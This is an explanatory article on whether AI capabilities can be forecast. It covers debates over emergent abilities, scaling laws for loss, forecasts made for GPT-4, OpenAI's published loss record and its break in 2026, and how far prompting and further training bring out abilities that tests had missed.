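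The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The researchers also found two groups in a real language model. Because training a large model from scratch many times would cost too much, they made 80 copies of a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset part of each copy's final layers to random values, and continued training the copies on news articles and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the training data, some copies scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing, while others scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. Copies of a version three times as large consistently scored about 25% or more.

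Part of the MMLU curve in the 2022 work may have the same cause. A model that knows some history but has not learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter will seem to know no history.

The distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak instead of two, so makers who watched only the loss could not have told which copies had failed. The model that learns to add while its average loss barely changes poses the same problem, but here the researchers observed it in practice. Their models were very small by current standards, however, and the language models were only partly retrained, so the variation between runs of a frontier model could be quite different.

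### Disputes about words, scales and facts

Some of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, call a property emergent when a system reorganises so that a much simpler description is enough to predict what it does. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. This kind of change can be gradual. A computer program that fails until someone adds its last missing piece improves suddenly, but they would not call the improvement emergent. They therefore think a sudden rise in a language model's score is the wrong thing to look for. In their view, researchers have to find compact, general mechanisms inside the model before they can claim emergence, and the evidence so far is incomplete.

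The philosopher Vladimír Havlík also thinks that the argument about metrics misses the point, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that the abilities of neural networks are truly emergent because nobody can in practice derive them from the behaviour of individual neurons. One piece of evidence comes from earlier experiments, which found that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion could affect the result of training as much as choosing all the weights afresh.

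Havlík and Krakauer and colleagues could agree on every test score and still disagree about what "emergent" means. The definition makes no difference to makers who want to know what their next model will do, because a program that starts working only when its last part is in place can surprise them whatever it is called.

Calling an improvement a "jump" also implies a scale on which to measure its size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. Test scores can rank models, but they cannot show that one improvement was twice as large as another, because equal steps in a score may correspond to very unequal steps in ability.

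In the three-digit addition results, for example, accuracy rose from 1% to 8% to 80% as model size increased from 6 billion to 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. In percentage points, the second step was about ten times as large as the first, which looks like a sudden leap. Another common scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which also underlies the formula for ability and difficulty given earlier. On that scale, the steps were 2.2 and 3.8. Because the second step covered a much larger increase in size, the improvement per doubling in size slowed from about 1.9 to 1.0.

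Lewis gives a more recent example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes were the true scale of capability, that one update would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions instead, such as whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk.

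Lewis's argument undermines claims about how large or sudden an improvement was in general. It doesn't affect the findings that one model can solve a task that another doesn't when they differ only in their random seed, and that forcing a pattern on some attention heads makes an ability appear earlier. It also doesn't affect a user who needs 90% of invoices to be right, because that user has already fixed the scale and the threshold.

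The empirical disagreements have narrowed since 2023. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden emergence but not others, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training.

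Researchers do not yet know which sudden changes in behaviour come from a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking a particular case by changing the metric, separating the easy questions from the hard ones, varying the prompt and looking for a mechanism. Researchers can do all of this with a finished model, but to measure the effect of luck they would have to train the model again with other random seeds, which is prohibitively expensive at large scales. A company that trains its largest model only once therefore cannot tell whether a different seed would have given the model an ability it lacks.

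## Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Before a company starts its largest training run, it can usually work out how well the finished model will predict text. It trains small models with increasing amounts of compute, measures each one's loss, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the size of the large run. Forecasting which tasks the model will be able to do is much harder, and attempts have had mixed results.

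### The scaling law for loss

A common form of the curve is

L(C) = L0 + a · C^(−b)

Here L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. L0 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict what name a novelist will give the next character. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve; a is the amount of loss above L0 at the starting size, and b determines how quickly that excess shrinks as compute increases.

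Suppose a company measures compute in multiples of its smallest run, and the fit gives L0 = 0.6, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1.

| Compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 |

The company might train only the first three models and forecast the loss of the other two. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, so the reductions shrink from 0.16 to 0.13, then 0.10 and 0.08.

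Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, start from a more detailed law that treats a model's size and its training data separately. For N parameters and D tokens of text, it is

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If makers divide their compute optimally between size and data, the detailed law reduces to the simple one, with b = αβ/(α + β). For example, if α and β are both 0.2, b is 0.1. But researchers disagreed about the best division. As Lourie and colleagues recount, Jared Kaplan and others concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, so makers trained several early language models on too little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and others found that the two should grow at the same rate.

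Curves that give nearly the same predictions for small models can give different ones for large models. Suppose the company in the example leaves out the floor and fits L = 1.4 · C^(−0.0514) instead. This curve matches the table at C = 1 and C = 100 and is less than 0.01 off at C = 10. At C = 10,000, it gives 0.87, while the first curve gives 0.92.

Lourie and colleagues found that carelessly chosen training settings harm forecasts more than the choice of formula does. These settings, or hyperparameters, include how far each training step moves the weights. They estimated scaling laws from models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not recover a law. With 64 they could see one, though it was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to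 their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tunes the small models badly will confuse the effect of bad settings with the effect of size. Lourie and colleagues advise caution even when the models are carefully tuned, because small errors in the fit compound as the curve extends.

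*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) argues that these systems are unusual because they combine predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. The predictable loss encourages companies to pay for ever larger models, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard for them to anticipate the consequences of releasing one.

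A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if its skills arrive suddenly, because the average combines the effects of many skills. Suppose a model picks up 1,000 skills as its makers scale it up, and each arrives suddenly and lowers the average loss by 0.0001. The total fall of 0.1 will look like a smooth curve. Someone who knows the curve can estimate how many skills the model will have at a given amount of compute, but not which ones.

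### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI tried to forecast both loss and skill for GPT-4, and described the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. It did this by fitting the formula L0 + a · C^(−b) to models trained with the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

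The skill was writing short programs. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and OpenAI assumed that scores on it would follow the formula

−average[ln(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Suppose that a small model has a typical pass rate of 20%, which makes the left-hand side 1.61. If k = 0.2, ten times as much compute multiplies this by 0.63, which corresponds to a pass rate of 36%. A hundred times as much compute gives 53%.

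The small models in this forecast used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

The method could not forecast abilities that small models never showed, which matters more than that error. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The method could therefore forecast only how much better GPT-4 would be at things small models already did occasionally.

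OpenAI also described a task on which the trend from smaller models was misleading. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a decision by what the person knew at the time. For example, accepting a bet that will probably lose a lot of money is a bad decision, even if the person happens to win. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones were more likely to get such questions wrong. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got almost all of them right.

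The people who trained GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2025, had a similar experience. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among them, quotes one as saying that test loss is predictable and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

### From loss to test scores

Forecasters often predict a model's loss from its training compute, then predict its test score from the loss. The second prediction is frequently wrong.

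Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model gives the right option a probability of 40%, up from 20% in a smaller one. Its loss on the right answer has fallen by a predictable amount. If the most likely wrong option has risen from 25% to 30%, the larger model now answers correctly, but if it has risen to 45%, the model still gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is the same. A forecaster would have to predict how the probability of every wrong option changes on every question, and a model that is learning about a subject often gives plausible wrong answers higher probabilities too.

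Scores on other kinds of test can also be erratic. As models grow, some scores stay flat and then rise, some fall, and some fall and later recover. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found reliable trends on as few as 39% of tasks.

Other findings about this step are more encouraging. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss got about equal scores whatever their size. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that extends this to models with different architectures, training settings and even tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), provided that the pretraining data stay the same. Suppose a company has a model with a loss of 0.80 that passes 60% of a coding test. If it trains a cheaper design on the same data and reaches the same loss, it can expect a score of about 60%.

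That is useful for choosing between designs, but much less useful for forecasting a new frontier model, whose loss will be lower than any the company has reached before. The company has no earlier model with a loss of 0.75 whose score it can look up, and it has probably changed the training data as well.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, and Pachocki proposed that developers use loss to compare models and as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code. According to Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the figures use natural logarithms, so a loss of 0.99 is about 1.43 bits per token. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean). The losses below come from overfeed.news'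 *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which it expects |

A forecaster who was told in 2022 that the middle column would rise from 37% to 47% could have concluded that the later model would be better at completing code, but would have had no reason from those numbers to expect it to prove new theorems. This is what Yudkowsky meant by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. The last row has the same weakness, because a forecast of transformative capabilities at 0.68 doesn't identify a particular ability for the makers to test for.

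The figure of 0.76 also covers only OpenAI's models. The company's post-training changed a great deal over the same years, so another company's model could reach the same loss on the same code without performing as well at mathematics.

#### The break in early 2026

Forecasters would also have been wrong about when these losses would arrive. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record of OpenAI's loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate but takes about eleven months at the new one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, says that different ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten.

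This is consistent with the scaling law, because the law relates loss to compute, while OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI had multiplied its compute by the same factor every year without changing its methods, the law implies that the loss would have fallen more and more slowly. Either compute grew much faster in 2026, or OpenAI improved its methods enough to get a lower loss from the same compute.

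gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, thinks that both happened, for fairly ordinary reasons. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then used compute it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four, so the timing fits. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat.

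If gw is right, part of the speed-up came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI could do only once. Extrapolating from the new rate would then be as unwise as extrapolating from the old one was. Starting from a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach the 0.68 to 0.70 window in five or six months at the new rate, or in about three years at the old one.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the record could also be partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o is another possible source of error. If the same file makes 100 tokens under the old tokenizer and 95 under the new one, a model that predicts the file equally well will have a loss about 5% higher per token. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early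 part of the record look too flat, but it would not produce the fall in 2026.

Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code without making them better at other things. Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than anything the models had trained on. The three losses were strongly correlated, which is some evidence against Ord's objection, though OpenAI's models could be different.

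Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies test on different code, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared.

#### Why other measures show no such break

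The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and METR has a similar index of its own. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in either index when OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster.

In a note of 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation. Loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, one token at a time. On a benchmark, the model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, and models differ in how well they use those tokens. If OpenAI's models improved mostly at using them during 2024 and 2025, and mostly at prediction during 2026, their benchmark scores could have risen steadily throughout.

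Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, gives examples of models whose loss did not match their scores on a capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902), yet it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4o and o1 had equal losses, but their scores were 15.5 points apart.

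Forecasters therefore also have to predict progress in post-training, which has come at different times in different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted a year later. Anyone who forecast Anthropic's progress from its own past would have missed this doubling in pace. The industry-wide trend would not have helped them predict it either, because the leading company's pace had already doubled.

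### What people forecast, and what happened

People can also forecast abilities by judgement, using whatever evidence they like. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems for secondary-school students. In 2021, when the best model solved about 7% of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of future scores from Hypermind, a professional forecasting firm. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022 and about 50% by mid-2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

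The same forecasters made smaller errors on other questions. They expected a score of 57% on the MMLU exam questions, and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading pictures, expecting 70% when the result was just under 67%. Their largest error was on mathematics, where they had to guess when researchers would learn how to make language models work through problems in steps and train them on enough technical text.

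Two people who had thought about AI progress for years did somewhat better on a harder question. Around the turn of 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, estimated the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, and both thought it more likely than not that no system would. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard. One event cannot refute a forecast of 8%, but the result favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least two to one.

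Within sixteen months, AI went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that only a few years ago people mocked frontier models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis while working with internal Claude models. djbinder also counted solutions to the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most, and found that 32 were solved in the six months to early December. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

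A straight-line forecast from that history would have allowed for one or two. Mathematicians' reactions suggest that few of them had a better forecast. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments in the days after OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "was complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". These comments are weaker evidence than forecasts written down beforehand, because they rely on people's memories of what they had expected, and the people who contributed may have been the most surprised.

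Knowing that a model can do research mathematics is not enough to predict which problems it will solve. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems. The release covered 372 of them, or 9%, and the model had fully solved 63% of those and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which would have implied about 1,800 solutions on the new list.

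Only 21% of the 372 successes were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the rest were general proofs. Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, slightly less than their share of human results over the previous decade.

### How far ahead forecasts hold up

Forecasts of broad averages have been more accurate than forecasts of particular abilities. One approach uses the scores of existing models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gathered benchmark results for about 100 public models and found that a few factors accounted for most of the differences between them. Using these factors, they could predict stronger models' results from those of weaker ones, even on some tasks where the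 ability had seemed to emerge suddenly. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. The method works when a benchmark for the ability already exists and the weaker models show at least a trace of it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. A simple linear formula using only a base model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. If two of these models have the same loss and one came out a year later, the formula puts the later one 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of that progress came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov did not use the formula to predict the scores of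 new models, and is unsure whether it would apply to the closed models at the frontier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested predictions by hiding the later part of the data. The researchers used four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. They fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and checked each against the later data. They then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. They mainly tested how well each curve predicted scores up to six months ahead.

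For three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A forecaster in early 2024, before the first reasoning models existed, would have extended the only line available and missed both the jump and the faster growth. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not prepared models for such conditions. It also warns that the other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers easily, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

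Six months is a short time, but OpenAI's celebrated forecast of GPT-4's loss had a short horizon too. OpenAI made it after the run had started, and it had to hold only until the run ended, although it covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. The MATH forecast went badly wrong within eleven months. The 2026 break shows that a trend in loss by calendar date can hold for more than three years and then fail within a few months.

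A developer who trusts the trend in the ECI can plan for a gain of about eight points over the next six months, based on the rate of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites for the frontier. But that gain might come from better mathematics, better programming or small improvements on every test, so the developer would still not know which new abilities to expect.

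## Abilities that better prompting, tools or further training bring out

Once a model exists, its makers can test its abilities instead of forecasting them. But its score depends on how they word the questions, which tools they connect and how many attempts they allow. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation:

elicitation gap = best score the model can reach − score in the test

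Nobody knows the best score a model can reach, so testers use the best score anyone has reached so far. The gap they measure is therefore a minimum, and it can grow long after the test even though the model's weights stay the same. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) allows for this by giving two forecasts for AI agents on three benchmarks. One assumes little effort to improve the agents' prompts, tools and scaffolds (the software that runs a model as an agent), and the other assumes a lot.

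### One sentence in a prompt

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They used it through OpenAI's public interface and could not change its weights. On MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several steps of arithmetic, the model got 17.7% right when asked for the answer directly and 78.7% right when the researchers started its answer with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, another set of school maths problems, the same sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

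The model continued from that sentence by writing out its working. The researchers then gave it the question and the working together, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the first number it produced. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting. To see why it helps, suppose a shop has 23 boxes of 12 pens and sells 48, and the model is asked how many pens are left. If it has to answer immediately, it must get from the question to 228 in one step. If it first writes that 23 × 12 = 276, the 276 becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it only has to subtract 48.

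The sentence made little difference on two sets of one-step arithmetic problems, as this explanation would predict. It also didn't raise scores on common-sense questions. The largest version of Google's PaLM improved about as much as OpenAI's model, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith.

Not all of the improvements came from better reasoning. One task describes a coin that starts heads up and four people who each flip it or leave it alone, then asks whether it is still heads up. Without written working, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8%, far worse than guessing. When the researchers changed only the phrase that asks for the final answer, it scored 53.8%, so the low score mostly reflected the form of its answers. With the new phrase and written working, it scored 87.8%. On MultiArith, changing the phrase raised the original score only to 22.7%, so nearly all of the improvement there came from the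 written working.

The elicitation gap on MultiArith was therefore at least 61 percentage points. When the prompt also contained eight solved problems with their working, the model scored 93%, so the gap was at least 75 points.

#### Why nobody had noticed

Researchers at the time believed models learned to do such tasks from solved examples in the prompt. Jason Wei and others at Google had recently found that PaLM did much better on GSM8K when the examples included working. Kojima and colleagues point out that these researchers took the need for examples so much for granted that they did not report how the models did without any. Models with more than 100 billion parameters had also struggled with multi-step problems, so it was reasonable to think they lacked the ability.

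The makers could not easily have predicted this from smaller models, because chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more. They also could not have tried every prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^23 sequences of five tokens. Nearly all of them are useless, but testers have no list of the useful ones, so they try the wordings they can think of. In this case, they had not thought of a very simple one.

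Makers now train reasoning models to write out their working, so adding the sentence makes much less difference. But they did this only after someone had discovered that it helped, and they cannot measure how much a model would gain from a technique that nobody has invented.

### How much computing power a technique is worth

It is hard to compare a gain of 61 points on one test with a gain of 30 on another, or with a better score for answering questions about history. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, has four steps:

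1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its working, improved the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM on the maths benchmark GSM8K more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both versions on 780 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters. Without the prompt, Google would have needed at least about nine times as much training compute (540/62) to get the same improvement.

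Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques, using other researchers' published results. The table gives some of these estimates. The last two columns show the compute for any extra training, as a share of the original training compute, and the compute for each use, as a multiple of the compute needed without the technique.

| Technique | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost per use |
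|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out working | Maths word problems | About 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent that tests and revises its programs (LATS) | Short programs | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Maths word problems | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
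| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and gains ranged from 1 (no improvement) to over 3,900. The same technique can fall near either end of this range, depending on the task. Toolformer did not help with translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system, and InstructGPT's training did not improve performance on many standard language benchmarks.

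The figure of 3,900 mainly reflects a change in what the model tends to do. It does not show that InstructGPT was as capable as a model with 3,900 times the compute. A purely pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a request by writing more requests. Making it larger gives it more knowledge but does little to make it treat the text as an instruction.

The extra training usually used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Far more people can afford these sums, which exclude researchers' salaries, than can afford to train a frontier model.

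Combining techniques can also improve results further. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 12.5% when it answered directly, 43.0% when it wrote out its working, and 70.1% when testers took the most common answer from several such attempts. A tester who only had the model answer directly would have missed most of what it could do, and one who only had it write out its working once would still have missed a lot.

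Davidson and colleagues do not have high confidence in each figure, and they found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in more recent models. They also don't know how the gains change as models grow. A more important limitation for unforeseen abilities is that the measure cannot be calculated for a task that the model cannot do at all on its own. In 2023, researchers combined several copies of GPT-4 with web search and laboratory equipment. Given short instructions, the system looked up substances, planned procedures and ran the equipment to synthesise several chemicals. No amount of extra pretraining would let a model with no equipment do this, so the most novel abilities are missing from the table.

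### Equal loss, unequal ability

Companies have since made larger gains with reinforcement learning than with the techniques of 2022 and 2023. For example, in Kaplan's figures, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the even larger gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

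Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the ECI, Epoch AI's public index, shows a similar gap. The first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.3, and o1, from December 2024, scores 142.3. The 14-point difference is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. At that rate, the gain OpenAI made in seven months would have taken more than two years.

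o1 has different weights from GPT-4o, so this is not strictly an elicitation gap. Equal losses do not prove that the two started from the same pretrained model. o1 also writes out much more reasoning before it answers, so part of its advantage comes from extra compute at the time of use. Perhaps no prompt could have made GPT-4o perform like o1 in May 2024. But anyone who tested GPT-4o to judge what OpenAI could build at that level of pretraining would have badly underestimated it.

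The same effect appears as a steady trend in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov estimated in November 2026 that, at equal loss, their scores rose by 6.9 ECI points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That interval is 35% to 75% of the pace at which the best open-weight models improved.

Pretraining is therefore a poor guide to the most a model could do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that governments had largely based their frontier AI rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more advanced abilities. Ivanov calculates that if companies agreed to stop lowering their models' pretraining loss, and the trend for open-weight models applied to them, AI progress would slow by about half at most. It might slow by less, since companies that could not improve pretraining would have more reason to invest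 in everything else. Kaplan expects them to turn to reinforcement learning in particular.

### Does further training reveal an ability or add one?

Kojima and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt without changing the weights, so text-davinci-002 must already have been able to do the arithmetic. Further training changes the weights, so it could have created the resulting ability, or the ability could have been in the model all along.

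#### Small blue circles

Experiments with small image generators give unusually clear evidence that a model can have an ability before ordinary prompts can bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Each picture came with numbers describing the circle's size and colour. No picture showed a small blue circle, so a model could draw one on request only if it had learned to treat size and colour separately and combine them in a new way. Early in training, models asked for a small blue circle drew something closer to a kind of circle they had seen.

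The researchers saved copies of the models during training and tried three ways of getting each copy to produce a small blue circle. They gave an ordinary description like those in training, exaggerated the description by asking for a stronger blue, or altered the numbers inside the model directly by adding the component that corresponded to blue. With ordinary descriptions, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never learned. With either of the other methods, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

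Before that point, none of the methods worked. This makes it unlikely that the researchers had forced the picture onto a model that could not draw it, because they could have done that at any stage. They also took the part of a finished model that processes descriptions and put it into earlier copies. This let the copies draw small blue circles from about the same stage of training as the other two methods did. This suggests that the models had learned to combine size and colour by then, and that later training mainly taught them to connect this ability to the description.

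The researchers found something similar with photographs of celebrities. Their model never learned to produce women in hats from ordinary prompts, even after 2 million training steps, but after about 500,000 they could make it do so by changing its internal numbers.

Park and colleagues suggest that other generative models also have hidden abilities, but acknowledge that their set-up was simple and most of their data artificial. They also knew exactly which picture they wanted and which internal numbers to change to get it. The makers of a language model rarely know either, so the same method would not find an ability they had not thought of.

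#### Two readings

Pachocki has remarked that other techniques mostly harness what pretraining produces, which suggests that further training reveals abilities the model already has. Some experiments support this view because they used little extra training. To make WebGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 6,209 examples of people using a web browser to answer questions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about one ten-thousandth of the compute used in pretraining. It seems implausible that GPT-3 learned to read, judge relevance and write an answer from so few examples. It probably already knew how to do most of this, and learned when to do it and which commands to use in the browser.

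Kaplan instead writes that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. This description fits long training runs better, because the argument from small amounts no longer applies to them. It also fits tools, which supply something the model never had. If a model uses a calculator to multiply two ten-digit numbers, the calculator does the multiplication. The model recognises that the problem needs a calculator, and the new ability belongs to the system as a whole.

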